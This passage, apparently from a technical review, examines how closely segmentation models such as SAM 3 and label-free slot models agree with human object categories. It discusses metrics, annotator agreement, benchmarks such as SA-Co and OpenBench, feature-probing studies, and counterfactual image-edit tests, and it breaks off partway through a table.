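A square mask 100 pixels wide and a copy shifted sideways by one pixel share 9,900 pixels and together cover 10,100, so their IoU is 0.98. For squares 10 pixels wide, the same shift gives 90/110, or 0.82. A slightly inaccurate edge therefore lowers IoU much more for small objects.

To compute pmF1, Carion and colleagues take the images to which a phrase applies and pair predicted masks with annotated ones so that the total IoU is as high as possible. A pair is a true positive (TP) if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold. Any other predicted mask is a false positive (FP), and an annotated mask without a partner is a false negative (FN). They add up these counts over all the images and calculate

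F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

They do this at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, and average the results to get pmF1. Suppose an annotator outlined both the teddy bear and its reflection, and the model returned only the bear, with an IoU of 0.88. At the eight thresholds up to 0.85, F1 is 2/(2 + 0 + 1), or 0.67. At the other two it is 0. The average is 0.53, because omitting the reflection lowers the score by a third and the bear's rough edge lowers what remains by a fifth.

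IL_MCC uses the same counts, taken over whole images, together with true negatives (TN), the images for which the model correctly returns nothing:

IL_MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

In a set of 1,000 image-phrase pairs, suppose the phrase applies to the image in 160. A model that returns masks for 136 of these, and wrongly returns them for 24 of the other 840, has an IL_MCC of 110,400/134,400, or 0.82. A model that never returned a mask would be right for 84% of the pairs, but its IL_MCC would be 0 by convention.

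SAM 3's pmF1 of 0.659 and IL_MCC of 0.82 give a cgF1 of 0.659 × 0.82 × 100, or about 54. Carion and colleagues didn't use average precision, the standard measure for COCO, because it averages over categories. With tens of thousands of phrases, most of which occur once in the test set, that average would be mostly noise.

### Results on SA-Co/Gold

SA-Co/Gold, the most carefully annotated part of SAM 3's benchmark, has 51,800 phrases and 15,800 images. In 84.4% of its image-phrase pairs, the phrase applies to nothing in the image. SAM 3 scores 54.1, and Carion and colleagues estimate human performance at 72.8. The best earlier system, which combines OWLv2 and SAM, scores 24.6. Part of SAM 3's lead over that system probably comes from training on data that the same group collected in much the same way as the benchmark.

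SAM 3's overall score is 74% of the human one, although Carion and colleagues' code repository gives 75–80% for the benchmark. The share varies widely between the seven parts of SA-Co/Gold:

| Images or phrases | SAM 3 (cgF1) | People (cgF1) | SAM 3's share of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded scenes | 61.1 | 70.4 | 87% |
| SA-1B photographs | 53.7 | 64.3 | 84% |
| Sports equipment | 65.5 | 80.4 | 81% |
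| Web images with caption phrases | 47.3 | 64.1 | 74% |
| Phrases with attributes | 54.9 | 80.2 | 68% |
| Food and drink | 53.4 | 78.3 | 68% |
| Common concepts from the ontology | 42.5 | 71.6 | 59% |

This unevenness counts against the claim that SAM 3 has already acquired human categories in general. But its performance doesn't simply fall as concepts become rarer, since it does better on specialised sports equipment than on the concepts labelled common. Overall, boundary and membership errors seem to matter about equally. SAM 3 would score about 62 with its own masks and the human IL_MCC of 0.94, and about 63 with its own IL_MCC and the human pmF1 of 77.0.

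Three newer systems have come closer to SAM 3 than OWLv2 did, but none has clearly overtaken it. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, adapted Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to paint each matching object in its own colour. The adapted model, Vision Banana, scores 47.5 without SA-Co training data. Its IL_MCC of 0.84 is slightly above SAM 3's, but a separate language model helps it reject phrases that don't apply. With a verifier in a similar role, SAM 3 scores 61.2. Most of the remaining difference is in pmF1, where Vision Banana scores 56.0 and SAM 3 scores 70.8.

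*Falcon Perception* (Falcon Vision Team, 2026) reports a higher score than SAM 3 on a different measure, macro-F1, by 68.0 to 62.3. Macro-F1 averages over image-phrase pairs, so a picture of one dog counts as much as a picture of fifty. In pmF1, crowded pictures dominate because every object counts equally. Falcon's pmF1 is 62.1 and its IL_MCC is 0.64, which would give a cgF1 of only about 40. Which model agrees better with people therefore depends on how the measure weights objects and false alarms.

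*LLMSeg* (Hamdi, 2026) had the general-purpose model Gemini-3.7-Flash trace objects by listing points on a curve. On a sample of 2,500 image-phrase pairs, LLMSeg scored 36.4 and SAM 3 scored 45.4. These scores come from Hamdi's own test and aren't comparable with the published 54.1. LLMSeg and SAM 3 had almost identical pmF1 scores, at 55.4 and 55.2, so LLMSeg scored lower overall because it was worse at deciding whether the phrase applied. It failed on some images that contained the broader category but not the qualified one in the prompt.

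### Two ways to measure human agreement

The three annotators who independently marked part of SA-Co/Gold worked from scratch, without seeing SAM 3's output, but all three used the original SAM to make their masks. The shared tool may have made their outlines more alike than freehand drawing would have.

Carion and colleagues compared these annotations in two ways. In the *oracle* protocol, they kept the best-matching of the three annotator pairs for each image and phrase, then treated one member's masks as the truth and the other's as a prediction, which gave a cgF1 of 76.2. In the *random pair* protocol, they picked a pair at random for each item, scored the whole set, repeated this a thousand times and took the median, which was 55.5. IL_MCC was also lower in the random pair protocol (0.87 versus 0.99), as was pmF1 (63.4 versus 77.0).

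Carion and colleagues compared SAM 3's output with all three annotations and kept the best result, but gave a random annotator only one chance to match. The closeness of SAM 3's 54.1 to the annotator's 55.5 therefore doesn't show that the model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

Suppose half of all annotators include the frame in "mirror", half leave it out, and everyone draws perfectly. Two random annotators agree 50% of the time. A model that always includes the frame also agrees with a single annotator 50% of the time, but it matches at least one of three annotators 87.5% of the time, because all three leave the frame out in only one case in eight. The change in scoring alone raises the model's score by 37.5 points. The two reported figures also cover different material, because 54.1 includes many hard negatives that only one annotator labelled.

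The oracle comparison is fairer, but it favours people slightly. With two readings and three annotators, at least two must always agree, so the best human pair scores 100% where the model scores 87.5%. Carion and colleagues therefore describe the oracle figure as an upper bound on human performance. A fourth annotator judged the same way as SAM 3 would probably score somewhat below that bound, so SAM 3 may be closer to an ordinary annotator than the scores of 54.1 and 72.8 suggest.

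The 72.8 is partly an estimate. Carion and colleagues covered the hard negatives by collecting extra judgements on about a thousand image-phrase pairs in each of the seven parts and extrapolating from them. They also removed the usual option to mark a phrase as ambiguous, so people had to answer yes or no. Human IL_MCC is 0.94 on the whole benchmark and 0.99 on the triple-annotated subset, which suggests that people, too, sometimes accept hard negatives.

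### One human ontology or several

Much of the shortfall in a score of 55.5 may come from small differences in how annotators draw outlines. Two annotators who outline the same mug with an IoU of 0.85 get a pmF1 of 0.8 for it, although neither would say they disagreed about the mug. The score therefore doesn't mean that people share only about half of their object categories.

Other disagreements come from the phrase. Two annotators who read "mouse" differently probably both know that it can mean the animal or the computer device, and guessed differently about which was wanted. They may also agree on every fact about a chair but disagree about whether it is "cozy" or "large". People do seem to divide the world differently when they disagree about whether a mirror includes its frame, or whether a pile of broccoli or a pair of swimfins is one object or several. Even then, the same person may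 divide things differently depending on the task, counting broccoli florets when cooking and heads when shopping.

When Carion and colleagues used an early version of SAM 3 to count objects, it often returned a mask for each member of a group and another for the whole group. Both kinds of mask can be reasonable, but including both makes the count wrong. The researchers removed the duplicates by looking for masks that lay mostly inside others. This rule raised accuracy on one counting test from 84.8% to 94.0% without any change to the model's object categories.

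Human object categories are better understood as a family of overlapping inventories, from which people choose according to context, than as a single ontology. Training on human labels may therefore not have solved the problem, since there is no single inventory for a model to match. An example can help to show which inventory a user means. When SAM 3 was given a box round one correct object as well as the phrase, its pmF1 rose from 66.4 to 74.6. Some of this gain came simply from showing the model where one of the objects was, because the box was taken from the annotator's answer.

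### How open the vocabulary is

Only 6.98% of the phrases in SA-Co/Gold are absent from the human-checked, external and video training sets, compared with 57.25% in SA-Co/Bronze, another part of the benchmark. Carion and colleagues left the machine-labelled set, which has 38 million phrases, out of this comparison, so the share of phrases absent from all of SAM 3's training data may be even smaller. A new phrase may also be just a new combination of familiar words, such as a truck in an unusual colour.

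SAM 3 scores 42.6 on SA-Co/Bronze, about a fifth less than on SA-Co/Gold. New phrases may not have caused the drop, because SA-Co/Bronze has only one annotation to match, and some of its masks come from SAM 2 with existing boxes as prompts. OWLv2's score falls by more than half, from 24.6 to 11.7, so the test seems to be harder for other reasons too. In other respects SA-Co/Bronze is not very new to SAM 3, because all five of its image collections also supplied external training data. The correct response to 84.9% of its image-phrase pairs is to return nothing. A model could do well on many unfamiliar phrases by doing this, even if it couldn't recognize what they describe.

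Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Stepping Out of Similar Semantic Space for Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, found a similar problem with the standard tests for models trained on COCO. They used CLIP to measure how similar each test class's name is to that of the nearest COCO class, where 1 means that the names are the same. The average similarity was 0.98 for PASCAL VOC, 0.95 for the 59-class Pascal Context, and still 0.79 for the 847-class version of ADE20K.

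They then built OpenBench, which has 286 classes and an average similarity of 0.61. They searched existing datasets for images with classes far from COCO's, relabelled the classes that were too close as "others", and removed duplicates by hand. Some classes are fine-grained, such as "oystercatcher", where COCO has only "bird".

Some of the methods they tested keep CLIP frozen while the segmenter trains on COCO, and others adjust CLIP too. The table gives the mean IoU over classes, out of 100:

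| Method | Size of CLIP | CLIP during training | ADE20K, 150 classes | Pascal Context, 459 classes | OpenBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | Base | Frozen | 27.5 | 12.6 | 39.6 |
| CAT-Seg | Base | Adjusted | 31.8 | 19.0 | 36.1 |
| SED | Base | Adjusted | 31.6 | 18.6 | 33.3 |
| SAN | Large | Frozen | 32.1 | 15.7 | 43.4 |
| SED | Large | Adjusted | 35.2 | 22.6 | 45.6 |

With the smaller CLIP, the ranking reverses because adjusting CLIP helps on the standard tests but hurts on OpenBench. Presumably, CLIP becomes specialised in COCO's classes and loses some of what it learned from captions. Liu and colleagues conclude that preserving CLIP's original knowledge is crucial. Their results are less clear with the larger CLIP, where SED beats SAN on all three tests. SCAN, which they also describe as adjusting CLIP, has the best OpenBench score at 49.4, compared with 48.6 for their own method.

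OpenBench's vocabulary is further from COCO's, but every method in the table scores higher on it than on the other two tests, so it isn't harder overall. CLIP may well have been trained on captions that mention its classes, such as oystercatchers, and only the mask training lacked them. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can apply words it learned from captions to regions it learned to segment from other objects' masks. It can't show how a model would handle a kind of thing that nobody had photographed or described.

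### How the choice of names changes a score

Some benchmark errors are only differences in naming. The 847-class version of ADE20K and the 459-class version of Pascal Context both contain broad classes alongside narrower ones. If a model labels a region "door" and the annotator chose "double door", the benchmark counts the whole region as wrong, though few people would call it a mistake. Liu and colleagues avoided such overlaps in OpenBench.

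A model's score depends on the list of class names it is given, even when the images and correct answers stay the same. Liu and colleagues gave SAN and another method, MAFT+, increasingly long lists of irrelevant classes for the same ADE20K images, and performance fell steadily. These models assign each region the best-fitting name on the list, so every extra name is another chance of a mistake. If the list has neither the right name nor an "others" option, the model will always mislabel the region.

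But a longer list can also help. Carion and colleagues found that two detectors, Grounding DINO and LLMDet, did much better on SA-Co/Gold when they received 30 phrases at once instead of one at a time. A likely reason is that a detector given only the prompt "cat" may label a dog as a cat, but will choose "dog" if both words are available. So these models' scores depend partly on the list of alternatives, which someone who asks a robot for "the cat" doesn't supply.

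SAM 3 processes each phrase separately and avoids this dependence, but it is still sensitive to wording, such as "glass" versus "see-through object". Specialised labels cause similar trouble. On a collection of 100 detection datasets with technical class names, ten training examples per class raised SAM 3's average precision from 15.2 to 36.5, and Carion and colleagues attribute the low starting score to the names. In such cases, a low score may reflect a mismatch in names rather than in objects. Liu and colleagues show two more encouraging examples, in which their model still finds the right object after they replace "car" with "ferrari" or "building" with "opera house", but these are chosen illustrations and don't measure how often such substitutions work.

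### What agreement can show about valued objects

Agreement with annotators is good evidence that a person and a model can communicate about ordinary scenes. A parent can't give a robot a goal about a child if its model usually selects the sofa when given the word "child", and models with scores as low as OWLv2's would often fail in this way. Given SAM 3's results, it is reasonable to expect a usable mask for many everyday phrases, but there is a real risk that the model misses something or accepts a phrase that doesn't apply.

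The score doesn't reflect how harmful an error would be. Failing to segment a child lowers pmF1 exactly as much as failing to segment a piece of broccoli. A mask that omits a child's hand, where the hand is 3% of the child's visible area, has an IoU of 0.97, so it passes all ten thresholds and would count as perfect, although the hand may be what a planner most needs to avoid.

Best-of-three scoring is also lenient about which objects belong to a category. If two annotators leave a lifelike doll unmarked under "child" and the third outlines it, a model that outlines the doll gets full marks because its answer matches one of the three. This is sensible in a test of whether an answer is reasonable, but a parent who asks a robot to protect a child has only one meaning in mind. For that parent, the score against a single annotator would be more informative, provided the annotator shared the parent's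 purpose.

Annotators can also all agree and be wrong. If a doll looks enough like a child, every annotator may outline it as one, and the benchmark will then penalise a model that correctly leaves it out. Researchers could avoid this by arranging a scene with a child and a doll in known positions and using their record of which is which as the correct answer.

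## Comparisons with models given no human masks or words, and with human similarity judgements

SAM 3's agreement with annotators doesn't show how much of its way of dividing a scene it learned from them. A model trained only on photographs, with no masks or words, might divide the scene in the same places. If so, human labels mainly refine a division that models can learn without them.

### Dividing a picture without labels

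Most attempts use Slot Attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each small patch.
2. The model starts with a fixed number of slot vectors and scores how well each slot matches each patch.
3. At each patch, it converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If three slots score 2, 1 and 0 on a patch of brown fur, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
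4. It updates each slot using an average of the patches, weighted by that slot's shares, and then repeats the scoring, usually three times in all.
5. A decoder rebuilds the picture from the slots, and training reduces the error.

The slots compete because a larger share for one means a smaller share for the others. With only a few slots, the model can rebuild a picture more accurately if each slot covers patches that are predictable from one another, as patches of the same object often are.

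This worked on synthetic scenes of simple shapes but poorly on photographs, where much of the error comes from colour and texture. DINOSAUR, by Seitzer and colleagues (2023), rebuilds the features of another network, DINO, instead of the pixels. DINO is *self-supervised*, meaning it learns from images without labels. A "student" network receives one crop of a photograph and learns to match a "teacher" network's output for a different crop. If both crops contain part of a dog, features that identify the dog help the student match the teacher.

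Pretrained features seem essential. According to *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026), models that learn both the features and how to divide the image from scratch on natural images produce regions that don't match objects. The successful models rely on encoders trained on millions of images.

"Label-free" means only that no masks or words enter the training loss. People took the photographs and usually pointed the camera at a particular object, which helps explain why two crops of one picture often show the same object. Many of the training images for DINOv2, the next version of DINO, were chosen for their similarity to curated collections such as ImageNet. Users of slot models also set the number of slots, often to match the number of objects they expect.

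### Separating objects and outlining them

Researchers usually report two scores for these models. The *foreground adjusted Rand index* (FG-ARI) considers every pair of pixels that lie on annotated objects and checks whether the model and the annotation agree about putting the two pixels together or apart. If RI is the share of pairs on which they agree, and E is the share expected by chance,

FG-ARI = (RI − E) / (1 − E)

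*Mean best overlap* (mBO) is the average IoU between predicted masks and the annotated masks they overlap best. This report gives both scores out of 100.

Suppose a picture shows two teddy bears of 100 pixels each. One model gives each bear its own mask, but each mask also covers 100 pixels of the table. Another model outlines the bears perfectly but puts them in a single mask. Both models have an mBO of 50, because every IoU is 100/200. FG-ARI ignores the table, so it is 100 for the first model and 0 for the second. FG-ARI measures whether a model separates objects, while mBO also depends on how closely the masks fit.

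Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning*, compared slot models with SAM on eight datasets of synthetic and real scenes. Their model, FT-DINOSAUR, uses a DINOv2 encoder fine-tuned on COCO's photographs without the masks. The averages in the table leave out COCO, one of the eight datasets, because the slot models had trained on its photographs. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, added to the comparison High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES), a class-agnostic segmenter trained on 151,000 images with human masks. They tested it on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, two datasets of synthetic scenes containing realistic 3D scans of objects.

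| Model | Human masks in training | MOVi-E: FG-ARI | MOVi-E: mBO | Average of seven datasets: FG-ARI | Average of seven datasets: mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | No | 71.1 | 24.2 | 65.2 | 33.0 |
| FT-DINOSAUR (small) | No | 71.1 | 29.9 | 67.8 | 42.5 |
| SAM, fixed number of masks | Yes | 38.5 | 27.4 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| SAM, best settings | Yes | 84.7 | 69.7 | 76.1 | 73.2 |
| HQES | Yes | 87.2 | 63.8 | not tested | not tested |

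Rubinstein and colleagues reuse the earlier paper's scores for SAM and the slot models, so the two papers aren't independent. They emphasise the jump in mBO on MOVi-E from 29.9 to 63.8 and conclude that segmenters have largely solved the problem of dividing scenes into objects. Didolkar and colleagues emphasise FG-ARI, on which their model comes within about 8 points of SAM's average, even though SAM was trained on over a billion masks.

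Both readings are fair, but the mBO gap exaggerates how differently the models divide a scene. MOVi-E has 11 to 23 objects per picture, and the slot models had only 11 slots, so in most pictures they couldn't give every object its own mask. On MOVi-C, which has 3 to 10 objects per picture, the best slot model reaches 44.2 and HQES 65.4, a gap of 21 points compared with 34 on MOVi-E. Slot models also work on a coarse grid, which can make mask edges ragged without showing that the models divide the scene differently. FT-DINOSAUR first learns from pictures divided into 16 by 16 patches, and a short extra stage at 37 by 37 raised its mBO on COCO from 32.0 to 35.6.

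SAM's advantage depends on its settings too. For the "best" version, Didolkar and colleagues used the largest SAM, let the number of masks vary and chose the best confidence threshold for each dataset. With a smaller encoder and a fixed number of masks, SAM's average FG-ARI fell below the slot models'. SAM can produce separate masks for a child and the child's shirt, so its most confident masks may well include several parts of one object.

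Human masks therefore seem to help much more with outlines than with separating one object from the next. More photographs may not make up the difference, since DINOSAUR's performance on unfamiliar datasets stopped improving at about 16,000 training images.

### Whose objects the tests contain

A low score can mean that a model found the wrong objects, or that it found reasonable objects the dataset's designers didn't choose. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, point out that there is no agreed definition of an object, even outside machine learning. For practical purposes, they defined objects by the properties annotated in their datasets, but they acknowledged that one could also treat faces and edges as the objects and build shapes out of them. They also found that different segmentation scores ranked the same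 models quite differently.

The comparison is therefore partly circular, because it uses human labels to score whether a model can find objects without them. Didolkar and colleagues say that several of their model's apparent failures are arguably correct divisions that the annotation doesn't allow for. In one photograph, the model splits a motorbike into parts and puts two people in a single slot. This is a coherent way to divide the picture if the division has no particular purpose, but a robot meant to protect one of the two people couldn't use it.

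MOVi avoids some of this circularity. Software places each 3D scan in the scene and records which pixels belong to it, so no annotator has to decide where it ends. Somebody still chose what to scan as one item, but separate items are more plausibly objects than regions that merely have a name. SAM and HQES were trained on photographs but still did best on these scenes. This is good evidence for the optimists' view that models that learn boundaries from human masks can also find the edges of objects no person has outlined.

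### Choosing the mask that matters

Rubinstein and colleagues also asked whether good masks help with a further task. Their procedure, Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks (OCCAM), tries to stop a classifier from relying on the background. It has two stages:

1. A segmenter proposes masks. For each one, OCCAM replaces the rest of the picture with grey, crops it, and passes the result to a classifier such as CLIP.
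2. A selection rule picks the mask that is most likely to show the main object, and OCCAM returns the classifier's answer for that mask alone.

Of the two main selection rules tested, one chooses the mask on which five versions of CLIP are most certain on average, and the other chooses the mask that gives the highest probability to the correct label. The second rule can't be used in practice because it needs the correct label in advance. It is meant to show how well the system would do if it could find the right object.

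One of the tests, Waterbirds, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the classifier must label each bird as a land bird or a water bird. The score is accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where the classifier does worst.

| Source of masks | Selection rule | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole picture) | None | 83.6% |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Most certain | 83.8% |
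| FT-DINOSAUR | Correct label | 92.1% |
| HQES | Most certain | 86.8% |
| HQES | Correct label | 96.0% |
| True bird masks | Not needed | 96.7% |

Replacing label-free masks with HQES's masks added 3 or 4 points, while knowing the correct label added 8 or 9. On this test, finding the right mask among those available mattered more than whether people had supplied the training masks. That pattern did not hold on a set of generated images with unlikely backgrounds, such as plates in a swimming pool, where HQES's masks added 8 to 10 points and the correct label added only 5 to 8.

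In a check of 100 Waterbirds images, the correct-label rule chose something other than the bird in only 5, so it could rarely have succeeded by choosing a patch of background that happened to suggest the right answer. On ImageNet-9, another background test, the usable rule lowered accuracy from 91.9% for the whole picture to 88.6%, while the correct-label rule raised it to 95.2%.

This second stage resembles the household robot's problem of finding out which slot to protect. The classifier's certainty is a poor guide, because the classifier may be more certain about a doll in clear view than about a child half hidden by a sofa. Waterbirds has at least one object that is correct for everybody, but the right mask for a robot depends on who is asking and why.

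Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, agree that scores for finding objects are a poor guide to whether a model's representations are useful. Rubinstein and colleagues recommend segmenters, whereas Singh and colleagues test slot models in another way. They connect the slots to a language model, train the combination to follow instructions about images, and ask it questions. With a small language model, accuracy on the GQA test was 38.2% when random noise replaced the image, 53.2% with seven slots from a DINOv2-based version of DINOSAUR, and 57.8% with all 196 of DINOv2's patch vectors. Seven slots therefore provided about three quarters of the improvement over noise that all 196 vectors did. People's words entered this test through the language model and its training, so the result suggests that words are easy to attach to label-free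 regions, not that the slots already contained the words.

### What the features contain

Slot models might not be using information that their encoders already have. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for this information directly by freezing several networks and training a small classifier, called a probe, to determine from two patches' vectors whether the patches belong to the same object. Most pairs don't, so a probe that always output "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

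| Network | What it learned from | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Images alone | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | ImageNet class labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Images alone, by filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |

The probe learned from human masks in ADE20K, so people's idea of an object entered the experiment. That can't explain the differences between networks, though, because every network had the same kind of probe and the same masks. The best network had learned without any labels, which counts against the idea that words are needed for grouping the parts of an object. But MAE also learned without labels, and it scored barely above the baseline. This is a problem for natural abstraction if that means any capable learner will find the same objects. The kind of training matters, and DINO's practice of matching different crops may suit objects particularly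 well.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined what the probe was detecting. He measured how often it judged two patches of one object to belong together, depending on the distance *d* between them, and found that the results fit

P(same | *d*) = *a* · exp(−*d*/λ) + *c*

On COCO with DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart, with λ at about 5.5 patches and *c* at about 0.43. Accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5% for objects of two to four patches but 61.6% for the largest. Much of the high overall accuracy may therefore come from linking neighbouring patches. As Singal acknowledges, some decline with distance is expected because nearby patches tend to look alike.

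The part of the signal that doesn't fade with distance, *c*, seems to depend on the kind of object. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. With simple similarity between the patches' features, the gap was only 5 or 6 points. Two teddy bears on a shelf are therefore harder to tell apart using these features than a bear and a lamp. GroupViT, which learned from captions, has a similar weakness. Masks that outline each bear separately show which patches belong to which bear, and this may be one of the more important things that segmenters inherit from people.

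A model can learn to separate instances of a class more clearly without human masks. Didolkar and colleagues adjusted DINOv2 for finding objects without using any masks, and its features then separated instances better. Grouping the features with a simple clustering method gave an FG-ARI of 34.0 on COCO, compared with 27.4 before the adjustment.

Singal also found that the probe groups a part with its whole as readily as it groups two patches of the whole. This matches COCO's convention, which doesn't label parts separately, but not SAM's, which allows a mask for a child's shirt as well as one for the child. A single yes-or-no relation between patches can't represent both masks.

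Li and colleagues mention a comparison based on people's perception instead of annotators' masks. Participants judged whether two dots lay on the same object, and the similarity of patch features in self-supervised networks supported the same kind of grouping. This tests more directly whether people and networks divide a picture alike, because nobody has to name the object or trace its edge.

### Information inside a segmenter

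The reverse question is whether a segmenter trained on outlines learns anything about the objects it outlines. In *Beyond the Encoder*, Pistos and Papież (2026) studied SAM 2's *object pointers*, each a list of 256 numbers that the model produces for a segmented object and uses to track it across frames. They adapted SAM 2 to outline tumours in medical scans, froze its weights, and trained a linear classifier on the pointers.

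For two classes, the area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Among 489 patients with three types of cancer, the pointers reached an AUC of 0.781 for identifying the type, and features from SAM 2's image encoder reached 0.836. The pointers did better at predicting whether a cancer would return within two years, with 0.631 against 0.504 for the encoder features.

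The masks contained no information about cancer type or recurrence, so by learning to outline tumours, the model learned more about them than their outlines. This makes it plausible that a class-agnostic segmenter represents some differences between a child and a doll even though its training masks had no names. But the evidence is limited. The comparison isn't like for like, because the encoder features had a more complex classifier and further training. Only 67 of the 427 patients in the recurrence test had a recurrence, and an AUC of 0.631 is far too low to rely on. Results from these scans also aren't evidence of how well SAM 2 distinguishes everyday objects.

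### Attaching words to visual groups

If features learned without labels already group objects the way people do, a few examples should be enough to teach a word. Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, tested this with nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal". A frozen DINOv2 extracted features from the images, and simple learners had to work out what each word covered from a few examples. One learner averaged the features of each word's examples and gave a new image the word with the closest average.

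The learners did best when a word covered one existing category, and nearly as well when it covered two that looked alike. Their accuracy fell as the categories became more different, almost to chance when they were far apart in the features. To separate the effects of appearance and meaning, Vera chose pairs of categories for which visual and semantic distance disagreed. Visual distance explained 24.5% of the variation in accuracy that semantic distance left unexplained, while semantic distance explained only 0.2% of what visual distance left unexplained.

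This supports the optimists for words like "dog", whose members mostly look alike. It is less encouraging for "toy", "tool" or "furniture", which people group by use, and it suggests that a decoy would easily fall under "duck". The learners were small and simple and used low-resolution images, and a larger model that can change its features would do better. Still, these learners relied more on human labels for categories that depended less on appearance.

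### Which objects people find alike

Labels indicate which things belong to a category but not how categories are related. People also know that a mug is more like a bowl than a ladder, and such similarities affect how they extend words to new things. Psychologists measure these similarities with the *odd-one-out* task, in which a participant picks the one of three pictures that fits least well with the others. Someone who picks the chair from a child, an adult and a chair treats the child and the adult as the most similar pair.

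The largest collection of these choices uses THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, and contains about 4.7 million answers from online participants. There are over a billion possible triplets, so researchers fit a model to fill in the rest. It gives each object a vector and turns the similarities *s* between pairs into probabilities:

P(*i* and *j* are the pair) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)]

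A vision network can do the same task without being trained for it. Researchers compute the similarity between its vectors for each pair of pictures and count the picture left out of the most similar pair as its choice. Random guessing would match a third of people's answers, and because people disagree with each other, even an ideal model could match only about 67%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many networks with these judgements in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022). A network's training data and objective strongly affected how well it matched the judgements, but its size and architecture made almost no difference. Among self-supervised networks, those trained to match different versions of a picture came closer to human judgements than those trained to solve jigsaws or predict how far a picture had been rotated. Networks trained on larger and more varied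 data, including captioned images, generally did better than those trained on ImageNet alone, but no network reached the human ceiling.

The researchers then fitted a linear transformation of each network's features to the human choices, which brought the better networks to about 60%. The improvement carried over to two other sets of human judgements. A linear transformation can only recombine and reweight existing features, so the networks must already have had much of the relevant information but weighted it differently. Human supervision here seems to sharpen what the networks had already learned. The networks represented food and animals well but did poorly on concepts related to royalty or sport, which depend more on social roles than on appearance.

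In 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues extended this work in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. People organise objects in levels, from broad kinds such as animals down to particular breeds, and vision networks don't capture all of these levels equally well. The researchers fitted a "teacher" model to human odd-one-out choices, used it to generate similarity judgements for a much larger set of images, and trained other networks to reproduce them. They also collected new judgements from 473 people on both broad and fine distinctions. The retrained networks matched human judgements more closely across the levels and performed better on some unfamiliar images. As with SAM 3's AI verifiers, most of the "human" judgements in this training came from a model, so its mistakes could have spread to the networks trained on them.

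Models trained mostly on text can acquire a similar structure. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements on the 1,854 THINGS objects from a language model, which received written descriptions, and a multimodal model, which received pictures. They summarised each model's choices with 66 dimensions, many of which they could interpret, and found clusters of objects much like those in human judgements. They describe the match as close but not identical. Both models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so the match isn't evidence that learners find human concepts without human labels. The study also shows that a model can reproduce much of how people relate objects without locating any of them in a picture.

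A segmenter whose similarity judgements match people's is more likely to agree with them on new cases than one that matches only their masks. Two models might both apply "child" correctly to every training photograph, while one represents children as close to adults and the other as close to dolls. They would probably differ on a child in an unusual costume, and an odd-one-out test could reveal the difference beforehand.

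Similarity doesn't determine where a category stops. A person and a model could agree exactly on how closely a decoy resembles a duck and still disagree about whether that is close enough to count as one. The human judgements are also averages over strangers with no particular purpose, and a parent may care about differences those strangers would ignore. To a child, the teddy bear they have slept beside for years is not interchangeable with a new one from the same shop, though the two would be nearly identical on any of these measures.

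## Tests on edited images and unfamiliar domains

Few ordinary photographs contain decoys or other borderline cases, so they rarely show where a model and a person would disagree about what a word covers. Researchers can create such cases by editing photographs, or look for them in cartoons, aerial images and other pictures that differ from most of the training data.

### Changing one property at a time

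The most drastic edit removes the named object. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, HalluSegBench, which pairs each picture with an edited copy in which the object is missing or replaced. A model should return a mask for the original and nothing for the copy. If it still returns a mask for "toothbrush" after the toothbrush has been removed, it is probably relying on context, such as the sink. Removing an object can't reproduce the decoy problem, though, because a decoy is in the picture and the difficulty is naming it correctly.

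Liang and colleagues built CAFE (Counterfactual Attribute Factuality Evaluation), a test that changes one property of an object in a photograph but leaves the object and its outline in place. Gemini 3, a Google model, wrote editing instructions for objects in photographs from COCO, LVIS and SA-Co/Gold, and the image generator Nano Banana 2 followed them to produce 48,423 edited pictures. Annotators discarded pictures with visible faults, misaligned masks or implausible edits. Three reviewers checked the rest and kept a picture only if at least two agreed that the edit was reliable and made sense. This left 2,146 pictures, or 4.4% of the total.

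Each picture has a valid phrase, which applies to the edited object, and a misleading phrase, which doesn't. The last two columns show how SAM 3 did:

| Edit | Pictures | Example | Valid phrase | Misleading phrase | Misleading phrases accepted | IL_MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 1,111 | A vase coloured like a watermelon | "vase" | "watermelon" | 10.3% | 0.777 |
| Context | 593 | A teddy bear in a snowy landscape | "teddy bear" | "polar bear" | 7.9% | 0.857 |
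| Material | 442 | A dove turned into crystal | "amethyst crystal" | "living dove" | 66.3% | −0.241 |

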